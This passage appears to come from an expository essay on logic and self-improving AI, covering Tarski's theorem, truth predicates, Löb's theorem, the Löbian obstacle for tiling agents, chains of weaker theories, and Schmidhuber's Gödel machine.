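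That assumption is also enough for the general case. If T proves that p stops on every input, then for each number n it proves that p stops on n, and by the assumption p does stop on n. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) states more generally that assuming T's proofs are right about sentences that begin with ∃ and have n alternating blocks of quantifiers is equivalent to assuming the same about sentences that begin with ∀ and have n + 1. With n = 0 this is the result about consistency. Each further level requires a stronger assumption, which *The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019) describes as equivalent to a stronger notion of consistency.

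Engineers can often avoid the extra requirements of a ∀∃ statement by specifying a time limit. "p stops on every input" is a ∀∃ statement, but it becomes universal if we add "within 1,000 + n² steps, where n is the input's length", because anyone can check a given input by running p for that many steps. The rule that a new checker accepts only what the old one could prove becomes universal if it also limits the length of the old proof.

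A compiler specification could likewise require the compiled program to give its answer within ten times as many steps as the source program takes, with a generous limit on how much faster it may be. The limit on slowdown would also rule out optimisations that make programs much slower. The proof would be harder, because it would have to establish the limits as well as the outputs.

### Why a language cannot define its own truth

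The last row of the table needs a formula True(s) that holds of the code of a sentence exactly when the sentence is true. For every sentence φ of T's language, it would have to satisfy

True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ,

where ⌜φ⌝ is the number that codes φ. Alfred Tarski's theorem, published in 1933, shows that no formula of the same language can do this.

The proof uses the device behind the self-printing program, a template that receives its own code. Let sub(n, n) be the code of the sentence we get by taking the formula with code n and putting the number n in place of its variable. Computing it is ordinary text editing. Now define

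D(n): ¬True(sub(n, n)),

and let d be the code of D. The sentence D(d) is ¬True(sub(d, d)), and sub(d, d) is the code of D(d) itself. So D(d) holds exactly when D(d) is not true. But the condition on True requires D(d) to hold exactly when it is true, and this is a contradiction.

With Prov_T in place of True, the same steps produce Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that T does not prove it. This leads to no contradiction, because a theory may fail to prove a true sentence. The contradiction with True therefore comes from combining self-reference with a predicate that is equivalent to each sentence it is applied to, not from self-reference alone.

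Tarski's theorem applies to any language that can describe its own sentences and has negation, whatever its order. Neither the language of second-order arithmetic nor the language of ZFC can define truth for its own sentences.

Arithmetic can still define truth for limited classes of sentences, such as universal (Π₁) statements. A universal statement is true if a calculation confirms its checkable part for every n. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) notes that the standard definition of truth for Π₁ sentences is itself Π₁, and that the same holds at every higher level. The contradiction doesn't return, because D contains a negation. The negation means that some n fails the check, which makes D(d) an existential statement, and the definition covers only universal ones.

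"Every universal statement that T proves is true" is therefore one sentence of first-order arithmetic, and by the earlier argument it is equivalent to Con(T). In general, according to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), a theory's language can state that the theory is right about a class of sentences only if it can define truth for that class. A gate that restricts its specifications to a fixed number of quantifiers never needs a soundness statement that arithmetic can't express.

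### Three ways to state that everything T proves is true

Even with no restriction on φ, one can write a sentence "if T proves φ, then φ" for each φ. A machine can recognise each of these infinitely many sentences by its form, just as it recognises PA's induction axioms. Stating them all in a single sentence requires a more expressive language than T's.

One option is to add a symbol for truth and axioms for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) describes the usual axioms for PA. An equation between numbers is true if both sides have the same value. A conjunction is true if both parts are true, a negation is true if the sentence it negates is not, and "for all x, φ(x)" is true if φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all true. The symbol applies only to sentences that don't contain it, which avoids Tarski's contradiction. With this symbol, one can state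 that everything PA proves is true, which logicians call the Global Reflection Principle.

The enlarged theory can express that PA is sound, but it can't prove this if induction applies only to formulas without the new symbol. Under that restriction, it proves no arithmetical sentence that PA doesn't already prove, and a proof of soundness would yield Con(PA), which PA can't prove.

Extending induction to formulas with the truth symbol changes this. One can then show that all of PA's axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth, and conclude by induction on the length of proofs that every theorem is true. Since 0 = 1 isn't true, PA is consistent. The language is the same in both cases, so all the additional strength comes from the induction axioms. Even without those axioms, the theory can prove that PA is sound if we add only the rule that a true disjunction, however long, has at least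 one true part.

Second-order arithmetic can also express arithmetical truth, because it has variables for sets of numbers and the truths of arithmetic form such a set. This method is closely related to adding a truth predicate, since saying that the number n belongs to the set of all x with φ(x) amounts to saying that φ is true of n. The truth-predicate theory with full induction proves exactly the same arithmetical sentences as ACA, a second-order theory that provides a set for every formula without set quantifiers.

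Here too, a weak theory can state a definition of truth without being able to use it. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) observes that second-order language can define truth for arithmetical formulas, but that RCA₀, a theory whose axioms guarantee the existence of little more than the computable sets, can't prove that the definition has the properties truth should have.

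First-order set theory is the remaining route. ZFC proves that the set of whole numbers exists, defines truth in it by the same clauses, and proves PA sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) explains why being first-order doesn't limit ZFC here. Third-order logic over the numbers is the same as second-order logic over a larger structure that also contains sets of numbers as objects, which is the same as first-order logic over a structure that also contains sets of those sets. Set theory treats all these sets as objects, so its first-order quantifiers already range over them.

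None of these methods covers the theory that uses it. The truth symbol for PA applies only to sentences in PA's language, but a program that adopts it will begin to write proofs that contain the symbol. Weaver makes this objection to using a truth predicate for self-trust, because the predicate covers reasoning in the original system but not in the augmented one. A second truth symbol would cover the first augmented system but not the system created by adding that second symbol.

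### Why verification projects use higher-order logic anyway

Myreen's theorem about the toy compiler could be proved in PA, with programs coded as numbers, but the proof would be tedious to read. Higher-order logic lets people state facts about programs roughly as they think of them. For example, applying g to each item of a list and then f to each result gives the same list as applying "g, then f" to each item once. In higher-order logic, this is one sentence that begins "for all functions f and g". In arithmetic, f and g would have to be codes of programs, and the sentence would need extra conditions requiring those programs to stop.

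Definitions are also easier in higher-order logic. Modeling a processor often requires defining the set of states it can reach from a starting state. In higher-order logic, a state is reachable if it belongs to every set that contains the starting state and the next state after each of its members. In arithmetic, a state is reachable if some number encodes a finite list of states that runs from the starting state to that state, with each leading to the next. Both definitions give the same states, but every proof about reachability that uses the second must also deal with how lists are encoded.

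The logics in use are also stronger than PA. The logic of HOL4, for instance, proves that PA is sound, so a project that verified a proof checker for PA in HOL4 could show that everything the checker accepts is true. But first-order ZFC is stronger still, so people who choose HOL4 over a first-order system mainly gain good tools and notation that suits programs.

### Whether the whole numbers need second-order logic

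There is a serious argument that first-order logic cannot fully capture what it means for a program to stop. Every consistent first-order theory has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold. In a model of PA + ¬Con(PA), some object satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of a contradiction in PA". No ordinary number satisfies it, so the object must be larger than every ordinary number. In this model, the search program that runs forever "stops" after a number of steps that is also larger than every ordinary number. A reasoner that understands numbers only through PA's axioms therefore cannot rule out an interpretation in which a program that runs forever counts as stopping.

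Second-order induction appears to rule out extra objects. The number 0 has the property "can be reached from 0 by adding 1 a finite number of times", and if a number has it, so does the next. By induction everything has it, so there are no extra objects. The argument is correct under full semantics, where the quantifier over properties ranges over every property, and the second-order axioms then describe only the whole numbers, up to a change of names.

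Full semantics, however, has no complete proof system. Suppose a system with machine-recognisable axioms and rules proved exactly the second-order sentences that are true in all structures. An arithmetical sentence φ is true exactly when "if the second-order axioms of arithmetic hold, then φ" is true in all structures, because the axioms have only one model, up to a change of names. A machine could then decide any φ by listing proofs until it reached the conditional for φ or the one for ¬φ. It could therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved no machine can do. So any sound proof system a gate could use leaves out some of the sentences that are valid under full semantics.

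The proof systems in use fit another interpretation, which the logician Leon Henkin introduced in 1950. In his general models, the quantifiers over properties range over a specified collection, which may leave some properties out. A second-order sentence can be proved from the usual axioms exactly when it is true in every general model that satisfies those axioms. Under this interpretation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, second-order logic is first-order logic with several sorts of variable. No second-order sentence can state that the collection leaves nothing out, because the sentence's quantifiers range only over that collection.

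This weakens the argument from the whole numbers. Second-order arithmetic, as a system of axioms and rules, cannot prove its own consistency either, so it remains consistent if we add the statement that it is inconsistent. The resulting theory has a general model with extra objects beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. The model's collection of properties does not include "can be reached from 0 by adding 1 a finite number of times", so induction doesn't apply to that property.

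Defenders of second-order logic have a partial reply. Väänänen and Wang showed in 2015 that the ordinary axioms of second-order logic prove that any two structures satisfying its description of the whole numbers match exactly. The proof pairs the two zeros, then their successors, and so on. Induction in the first structure shows that each of its objects gets a partner, and induction in the second shows that none of its objects is left over. A proof checker can verify this proof, and the result holds inside every general model, though the whole numbers in one general model may not match those in another. ZFC proves a similar theorem in first-order logic, so a reasoner who uses set theory can also prove that "the whole numbers" picks out one structure.

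The remaining advantage belongs to people who think they understand "all properties" in the full sense, not to a gate. Two gates with the same axioms and rules accept exactly the same successors, whatever semantics their designers intend. That understanding can still affect which axioms the designers choose. Someone convinced that T's axioms describe the real whole numbers has a reason to believe Con(T) and may add it to the gate's theory, but Con(T) is itself a first-order sentence.

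## Successors that will act on proofs of their own

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied programs that decide what to do by looking for proofs and that may build other programs that decide the same way. Their 2013 report, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, calls such agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats from one generation to the next. The most straightforward design doesn't tile, because an agent built that way can't approve even an exact copy of itself.

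### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose a program A₁ controls a laboratory furnace that must never get hotter than 900 degrees. A₁ can set the furnace to some temperature, replace itself with a new control program, or do nothing, which leaves the furnace cold. Suppose also that a computer model predicts the furnace perfectly, so that sentences about the furnace are sentences of arithmetic. Let Good(a) be the sentence "if the program in control takes action a, the furnace never gets hotter than 900 degrees".

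A₁ takes action a only after finding a proof of Good(a) in a theory T, and if it finds none, it does nothing. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's condition is slightly more general, since it allows an action if T proves that the action either achieves the agent's goal or changes nothing of importance.

The rule causes no trouble for ordinary actions. A₁ finds a proof that 800 degrees is safe and heats the furnace to that temperature. The designers need to believe that T is sound, but A₁ never has to prove anything about T.

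Suppose A₁ has the source code of a program A₂, which follows the same rule with the same theory but finds proofs much faster. Let b be the action of installing A₂. A₁'s rule allows it to install A₂ only if A₁ finds a proof of Good(b) in T.

### What the first agent has to prove

A₁ can get most of the way by reading A₂'s code.

1. The code sends a command to the furnace only after a proof checker has accepted a proof. So A₁ can prove that, for every action a, if A₂ takes a, then Prov_T(Good(a)).
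2. A₁ needs to prove that, for every action a, if A₂ takes a, then Good(a). Installing A₂ is then safe, because the installation itself heats nothing and A₂ leaves the furnace cold if it finds no proof.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, A₁ needs

∀a [ Prov_T(Good(a)) → Good(a) ].

This is a reflection principle for T, restricted to sentences of the form Good(a), and A₁ has to prove it in T.

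A₁ can't approve A₂ from A₂'s rule alone, even when T settles whether each available action is good. Suppose A₂ can choose only between 800 and 1,000 degrees, and T proves Good(800) and disproves Good(1000). If T is consistent, there is no proof of Good(1000) for A₂ to find. But if T were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including Good(1000), and A₂ might act on that proof. To rule this out from A₂'s rule alone, A₁ would have to prove in T that Good(1000) has no proof in T. If T is consistent, it can't prove this about any sentence.

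A₁ could instead run A₂'s search itself and confirm that it reaches the proof of Good(800) first. T can prove the result of any finished calculation, so this would give a valid proof that installing A₂ is safe. But A₁ would then have done all of A₂'s work, and the point of installing A₂ was that it works faster.

Weaver points out that the first agent must affirm in advance every judgement its successor might make about which actions are permitted, not just a single one. He finds the problem much easier if the successor may only think and not act.

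### Why the parent reasons about its successor in general terms

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that a parent cannot take the shortcut of running its successor first when the successor is smarter. If the parent could already work out what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be any smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict what smarter agents will do.

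In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself under this restriction. People already reason this way about machines. The LessWrong article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they understood how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would play well.

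Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* formalizes the restriction by allowing the successor's inputs, internal states and outputs to appear only inside quantifiers. A₁ may prove something about every action that A₂ could take, but its proof may not depend on knowing which action A₂ will take. The reflection principle above has this form.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference with two military machines. Engineers might use existing verification methods to show that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement. An artificial general that has to run a whole war would pose another kind of problem, because it would have far more freedom and far more opportunity to think of strategies that nobody expected.

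None of this shows that a self-improving system would reason by formal proof. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which includes the summary of *Vingean Reflection*, concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but defends proofs as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor. Expected-utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, does not respect the Vingean principle. Soares and Fallenstein add that people use formal methods when they want very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that an agent might do the same before replacing itself with something more capable.

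### Löb's theorem, line by line

Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Martin Löb answered the question in 1955 by proving something more general:

If T proves "if Prov_T(φ) then φ", then T proves φ.

The proof needs three facts about provability in T, written here as Prov.

- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves Prov(φ). Checking a proof of φ is a finite calculation, and T can reproduce it.
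- (b) T proves that if Prov(φ → ψ) and Prov(φ), then Prov(ψ). Joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
- (c) T proves that if Prov(φ), then Prov(Prov(φ)). This is fact (a) carried out inside T, and it takes textbooks many pages to establish in detail.

The proof also needs a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ", which the template device from Tarski's theorem supplies. Let E(n) be the formula Prov(sub(n, n)) → φ, and let e be its code. Then E(e) is the sentence L, because sub(e, e) is the code of E(e).

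Now assume that T proves Prov(φ) → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (Prov(L) → φ) | construction of L |
| 2 | L → (Prov(L) → φ) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | Prov(L → (Prov(L) → φ)) | fact (a) applied to line 2 |
| 4 | Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → φ) | line 3 and fact (b) |
| 5 | Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(φ)) | line 4 and fact (b) |
| 6 | Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)) | fact (c) |
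| 7 | Prov(L) → Prov(φ) | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Prov(L) → φ | line 7 and the assumption |
| 9 | L | lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | Prov(L) | fact (a) applied to line 9 |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

The argument doesn't use the assumption until line 8, so everything through line 7 holds for every sentence φ, true or false. At line 7, T proves that if L is provable, so is φ. If T also proves that φ is true if it is provable, then T can prove L, and from L it can prove φ.

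Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is 0 = 1, since a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. Löb's theorem also settles Henkin's question, because a sentence H that is equivalent to Prov(H) satisfies the theorem's assumption, so T proves H.

### What happens when the agent trusts itself

If T proved the reflection principle that A₁ needs, it would prove the instance

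Prov(Good(1000)) → Good(1000).

By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Good(1000), and A₁'s rule would let it heat the furnace to 1,000 degrees. The same holds for every other action. In the furnace example, T also proves that Good(1000) is false, so T would be inconsistent.

The designers can't get around this by adding the principle as an axiom. They can use the template device again to write down a theory with an axiom that refers to provability in that same theory, but Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that an extension of ZFC of this kind is inconsistent. Their agent compares each proposed action with a default course of action and needs a proof that the proposal is at least as good. With the extra axiom, it could prove this of every possible action.

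If T is an ordinary trusted theory such as ZFC, the argument for installing A₂ fails, and A₁ stays in control. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. Because of it, the gate rejects successors that follow exactly the rule the designers chose for the first agent, even unchanged copies of that agent.

Loosening the rule to accept a proof of a proof makes it too permissive. Define OK(a) as "Good(a), or T proves OK(a)", and let the agents take any action for which they can prove OK(a). This seems to remove the parent's difficulty, because if A₂ takes action a, then T proves OK(a), so OK(a) holds by definition. However, the definition also lets T prove "if Prov(OK(a)) then OK(a)" for every a. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves OK(a) for every a, and the new rule permits heating the furnace to any temperature.

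Fallenstein and Soares also describe a failure that doesn't look like a trick with formulas. An agent wants a button pressed eventually and doesn't care when. At each moment it can press the button or leave everything, including its own code, as it is. The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next moment it will either press the button or have found a good argument that waiting longer is still fine. It concludes that the button will eventually get pressed either way, so it can wait now. It reasons the same way at every later moment, so the button never gets pressed.

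They call this the procrastination paradox. They can turn the agent's reasoning into a formal proof in the inconsistent self-trusting theory. In ZFC, the proof fails at the step where the agent relies on its later self, so the agent presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the paradox, and anyone who weakens the obstacle has to make sure the paradox doesn't return. Fallenstein and Soares report that it did return, in almost the same form, in a system that replaced proofs with probabilities to try to avoid the obstacle.

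The button argument supports the view that the difficulty is more than an artefact of formal logic, since it requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning enough. But it covers only one kind of trust, in which each version may leave the job to the next and none ever has to do it. Human organisations have the same trouble with tasks that have no deadline, and setting a deadline usually fixes it.

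### Why a different order of logic makes no difference

The proof of Löb's theorem uses only facts (a), (b) and (c) and the sentence L, so it doesn't depend on what the quantifiers of T range over. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies the same ingredients, under their names in modal logic, and shows that they also cause problems in logics of knowledge and belief. A logic of knowledge normally assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, which has the form of a reflection principle. A common logic of belief assumes only that the agent believes no contradiction, which has the form of Con(T). Both logics are consistent as usually written, because their languages can't express sentences like L, but both become inconsistent when their languages are extended to express them.

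Löb's theorem applies to any theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check. This includes the higher-order logic of HOL4 as well as PA and ZFC.

Second-order logic with full semantics, which has no complete proof system, does not help A₁ or A₂. They must be able to recognise a proof, so they need a specific list of axioms and rules, and the theorem applies to that list.

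The strength of the parent's logic matters here, not its order. A parent that reasons in first-order ZFC can approve a successor that acts on proofs in HOL4's higher-order logic, because ZFC proves that everything HOL4's logic proves about numbers is true. A parent that reasons in HOL4's logic can't use the same argument to approve a successor that acts on proofs in ZFC, because it would have to prove that ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves every arithmetical sentence that HOL4's logic does, so ZFC would then prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent.

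### A chain of weaker theories

This suggests a way past the obstacle, which is to give each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Start with PA and add consistency axioms one at a time:

- T₀ is PA.
- T₁ is T₀ with the axiom Con(T₀).
- T₂ is T₁ with the axiom Con(T₁).
- T₃ is T₂ with the axiom Con(T₂).

T₃ is therefore arithmetic plus three consistency axioms. Let A₁ use T₃, and let each successor use the next theory down.

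| Agent | Theory | Consistency axioms | Which of these theories its successor may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | T₃ | Con(T₀), Con(T₁), Con(T₂) | T₂, T₁ or T₀ |
| A₂ | T₂ | Con(T₀), Con(T₁) | T₁ or T₀ |
| A₃ | T₁ | Con(T₀) | T₀ |
| A₄ | T₀ | none | none |

A₁ reads A₂'s code and proves that A₂ takes an action only if T₂ proves it good. Good(a) is a universal statement, because it concerns the furnace's temperature at every moment and the model computes each temperature. Every universal statement that a consistent theory proves is true, and PA can prove this. T₃ contains the axiom Con(T₂), so it proves that whatever T₂ proves good is good. A₁ therefore concludes that A₂ will take only good actions, and installs it.

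A₁'s proof covers every action A₂ can take, including the installation of A₃. A₂ uses Con(T₁) in the same way to approve A₃, and A₃ then uses Con(T₀) to approve A₄. But A₄ works in PA. To approve another agent that uses PA, it would have to prove Con(PA), which cannot be done in PA. It may still approve a successor that uses only finitely many of PA's induction axioms, since PA proves the consistency of any such fragment, but that successor's theory is weaker still. For goals that are not universal statements, consistency axioms are too weak. Fallenstein and Soares instead add to each theory a reflection principle for the theory below, covering every formula. They start from ZFC and note that an agent using T₇ could rewrite itself only seven times.

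Researchers have compared this dwindling supply to telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, which shorten as cells divide. Adding infinitely many consistency axioms does not remove the limit. An agent whose theory contains Con(Tₙ) for every n can choose a successor that uses T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, or any other Tₙ, but it has to choose a particular n, and each later successor must use a smaller one.

This objection is weaker in practice than it sounds. A program can recognise the axioms of Tₙ just as easily when n is a trillion as when it is three, and a trillion rewrites at one per second would last more than 30,000 years. The number falls much faster if ordinary operation also reduces it. Fallenstein and Soares treat an agent that leaves its code alone as a special case of one that rewrites itself into an identical agent, so each new decision by the same program also needs approval. At a billion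 decisions a second, a trillion steps last less than 17 minutes, though the designers could start from a far larger number.

The loss of strength is harder to dismiss. T₁ proves that a program that searches for contradictions in PA can safely be replaced with one that always answers "none found", but T₀ doesn't. If the theories use full reflection principles instead of consistency axioms, they differ in which programs they can prove will stop. In the hydra game, Hercules fights a monster shaped like a tree. Each time he cuts off a head, the monster may grow many copies of the damaged part. Hercules always wins eventually, whichever heads he cuts. PA can prove this for each particular height of tree, but not for all heights at once. A theory that adds the principle that whatever PA proves is true can prove it for all heights. So an agent may be able to prove that a program playing out these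 battles always stops, while the successor it has just approved can't.

This also limits what descendants can ever prove. A self-improving system might well have reason to adopt new axioms, as mathematicians have done, but the chain only allows it to give them up. However, every agent in the chain keeps all of T₀, and if T₀ is ZFC, that includes nearly all the mathematics that engineers use. A successor with slightly weaker axioms and a much faster search would find more of the proofs it needs than its predecessor would. Fallenstein and Soares say that the solution "does not seem particularly satisfactory", though they hope that it points towards better ones. Later systems avoid or soften the countdown, but each has restrictions or odd consequences.

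The designers also have to believe all the consistency axioms at the top of the chain, not just PA or ZFC. Anyone who trusts PA has good reason to accept Con(PA), and then Con(T₁), and so on. For the chain built on ZFC, Fallenstein and Soares derive the consistency of every level from the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite set so large that it can't be reached from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory. They point out that set theorists usually make the same assumption to show that ZFC is consistent.

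### Where the agent differs from a compiler

Verified compilers avoid these difficulties even though their work is also unpredictable. CakeML's developers did not foresee the programs that people would compile with it, just as A₁ cannot foresee the decisions of A₂. The semantic preservation theorem quantifies over the compiler's inputs and outputs, as the Vingean principle requires.

That one theorem shows in advance that a compiler does what it is supposed to do. In A₂'s case, only a proof that A₂ has not found yet connects an action with the goal. A₁ can show that there will be such a proof, but to conclude that the action is good, it also needs the premise that what such proofs conclude is true.

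Amin's reflective interpreter is in the same category as the compiler, because no change to it requires showing that the proofs accompanying later changes can be trusted. A₁ could also prove only that A₂ acts solely on valid proofs in T, which is the kind of guarantee Carneiro's relative compiler-verifier gives. People who trust T could then conclude for themselves that A₂'s actions are good. The obstacle arises only if A₁ itself has to reach that conclusion.

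Even then, engineers can sometimes make A₂ safe with a separate check. A fixed circuit between the control program and the furnace could cut the power at 890 degrees, with enough margin for the heat already inside. A₁ could then prove that A₂ is safe without considering A₂'s proofs. The same approach would work for the drone if its rules of engagement were simple enough to check before each shot. It would not work for the general, because nobody can write a short check for which orders will win a war.

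The case for unavoidable self-reference is therefore strongest for agents with open-ended goals and room for invention, but proofs about those goals are also the hardest to obtain. Before Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle, someone has to define winning the war in arithmetic and supply a model of the world accurate enough to prove theorems about it. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment. They expect it to be useful for reasoning about source code, where a self-improving agent would want the most confidence. That expectation is reasonable, but proving a compiler correct also involves reasoning about source code, and that proof did not require trust in future proofs. The obstacle applies to the part of the code that chooses actions because of proofs, and how large that part would be in a real system is an open question.

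Recent papers on self-improvement mostly try to design around the Löbian obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, but note that he gave no positive result, and they sketch conditions under which such agents do preserve their properties. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) models self-improvement as a loop with a gate. It argues that limits on evaluation and on the number of proposals can remove the failures that self-reference causes, but that better measures of quality can't.

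*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) overstates what Löb's theorem rules out. It claims that the theorem forbids full certification of a successor, and proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead. In the furnace example, the theorem rules out only a proof in T that a successor is safe because everything the successor proves in T, or in a stronger theory, is true. A successor that acts on proofs in a weaker theory can be fully certified, as A₂ was in the chain, and so can one that doesn't act on proofs at all.

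## Proving the new program no worse than the old one

The furnace controller A₁ could not install even an exact copy of itself, because its rule demanded a proof that everything the copy did would be good. A weaker rule lets A₁ compare instead. It may install a successor if it can prove that switching does at least as well as leaving the present program in place:

u(switch) ≥ u(stay),

where u is a number that measures how well things go from now on.

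An exact copy passes this test, apart from the moment lost in switching. Both sides of the inequality describe the same program in the same circumstances, so they are equal whatever that program does. A₁ can prove this without proving that the theorems of its theory T are true. If T were inconsistent and the copy overheated the furnace, A₁ would have overheated it too, so the copy would still be no worse.

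However, the guarantee is only relative. If the first controller ruins furnaces, its successors may too, so the designers need some other reason to trust the program they start with.

### Inside the Gödel machine

The best-known design with a comparative test is the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it as a computer with a single life of T time steps, where T is now a number and not a theory. Its memory holds a clock, inputs from the environment, outputs to it, and the software p. At the start p has two parts that share the computer's time. One is an ordinary problem solver, which may be poor, and any existing learning algorithm will do. The other is a proof searcher. The usual goal is to maximise expected future reward,

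u = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) ],

where r(t) is the reward at step t and E is the expected value, given the machine's state and the designers' assumptions about the environment. Time spent on proofs is time the solver can't use, so u takes the cost of searching into account.

The searcher works in a formal system that Schmidhuber calls A. Its axioms cover the machine and its surroundings:

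| Axioms about | Example |
|---|---|
| hardware | the pointer to the next instruction goes up by 1 unless the program jumps |
| rewards and costs | an input of 11 in a certain place adds 3 to the total reward |
| the environment | it follows some unknown deterministic program |
| arithmetic, probability and text | the standard laws of probability |
| the initial state | bits 7 to 9 of memory held 010 at step 1 |
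| utility | the formula for u |

The initial state includes the text of p, which contains the axioms. This causes no regress, for the same reason that a self-printing program causes none. Schmidhuber makes the same comparison.

Finding a proof by listing all proofs in order of length would take time exponential in its length. The searcher instead runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. Each technique w has a probability P(w), which shrinks as w gets longer. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique with a probability of at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps. A technique with probability 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and 1,024 in phase 13. If some technique would find a proof in f steps, the whole search takes at most a constant times f/P(w). This bound can still be very large, because 1/P(w) is about 10³⁰ for a technique made of 100 two-way choices.

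Proof techniques can add a line to a proof only through a few fixed instructions. One adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. A third turns part of the machine's current memory into a time-stamped theorem, for example that bits 6 to 9 held 1001 at step 7,775,555. The machine can therefore use its observations, and the results of programs it has already run, without deriving them from the axioms.

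A technique can also store a candidate rewrite, called switchprog. It then runs an instruction that inspects the last line of the proof to see whether it is a target theorem:

u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0).

The switchbit is a single bit, initially 0. If it is 1, switchprog takes over at step t₁; otherwise p keeps running, including its search for other rewrites. The theorem specifies the step because proving and switching take time. If too little time is left before t₁, the machine does not switch. Otherwise it sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and starts switchprog, which may overwrite any part of p.

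With ">", the machine must prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version with "≥", the test from the beginning of this section.

Schmidhuber doesn't commit the machine to a particular logic. The axiom system A must have axioms that a machine can list, and it must be strong enough to prove target theorems. His shorter 2005 paper, *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, cites a textbook on first-order logic for the rules of inference. The sample axioms and theorems quantify over time steps, numbers and probability distributions, all of which are objects in a first-order theory such as ZFC. The machine can refer to itself because it has its own program text and a description of its hardware, neither of which requires higher-order logic.

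In 2005 the design was still theoretical. The paper ends with the question of which generally useful theorems builders should add as axioms so that a practical machine wouldn't have to prove them from scratch.

### What "globally optimal" means here

Schmidhuber proves that if A is consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short because the utility of waiting already includes whatever the searcher would find later.

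Suppose the present solver would collect a reward of 100 over the rest of the machine's life, and a rewrite R would raise this to 110. Suppose also that if the machine kept searching for another week, it would find a better rewrite and end up with 150. Then u(stay) is 150, so the target theorem for R is false and the machine should keep searching. A greedy machine would switch to R because 110 is more than 100.

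"Optimal" here means better than anything this searcher would find later. A superior program doesn't count if its superiority can't be proved in A. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore such improvements, and replies that people can't do much either when no proof exists. His reply is hasty, since engineers regularly adopt improvements they have tested but not proved.

Consistency is also not always enough for the theorem to hold. If the machine runs for a fixed time and its probabilities can be computed exactly, a finite calculation gives both utilities. A can reproduce that calculation, so if A is consistent, it can't prove a false comparison between them. If the machine may run forever, there may be no finite calculation that settles which utility is higher. A consistent A might then prove a false comparison, just as PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that the endless search for a contradiction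 in PA stops. In either case, the axioms about the hardware and environment must also be true.

The feature that makes the machine wait for better rewrites also makes target theorems hard to prove. To show that R beats staying, the machine must put an upper limit on what its future search could achieve. It can't do this by proving that the search will never find a better rewrite, because a consistent theory can't prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in that theory. If the machine's life is finite, it could calculate what the search would find, but that would amount to doing the search.

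Whether the machine can prove that a rewrite is worthwhile can depend on its environment. Schmidhuber imagines an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the highest possible reward, while the machine's solver is in a long preparatory phase that earns nothing. Nothing the machine could discover would earn more than pressing the lever, so a short proof shows that it should start now. It may even delete its proof searcher, which it no longer needs. In more complex environments, the best strategy may be impossible to compute, or there may be no proof in A that it is better, and it is unclear whether the machine would ever make its first rewrite.

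Small rewrites are more promising because the machine has less to prove about the two futures when they have more in common. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine controls an agent with an empty fridge at eight in the evening, and the shops close at half past. The machine has no time to plan the best route. Under the relaxed test, it can adopt a limited change, leaving for the shop at once, and decide the rest of its behaviour later.

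### What Schmidhuber claims about rewriting the searcher

Marcus Hutter's earlier designs also search for proofs about programs, but they cannot modify the code that does the searching. Schmidhuber argues that they therefore keep constant slowdown factors, typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He says a Gödel machine can remove such factors if it proves that doing so is useful. His optimality theorem depends on the machine being able to modify all of its software.

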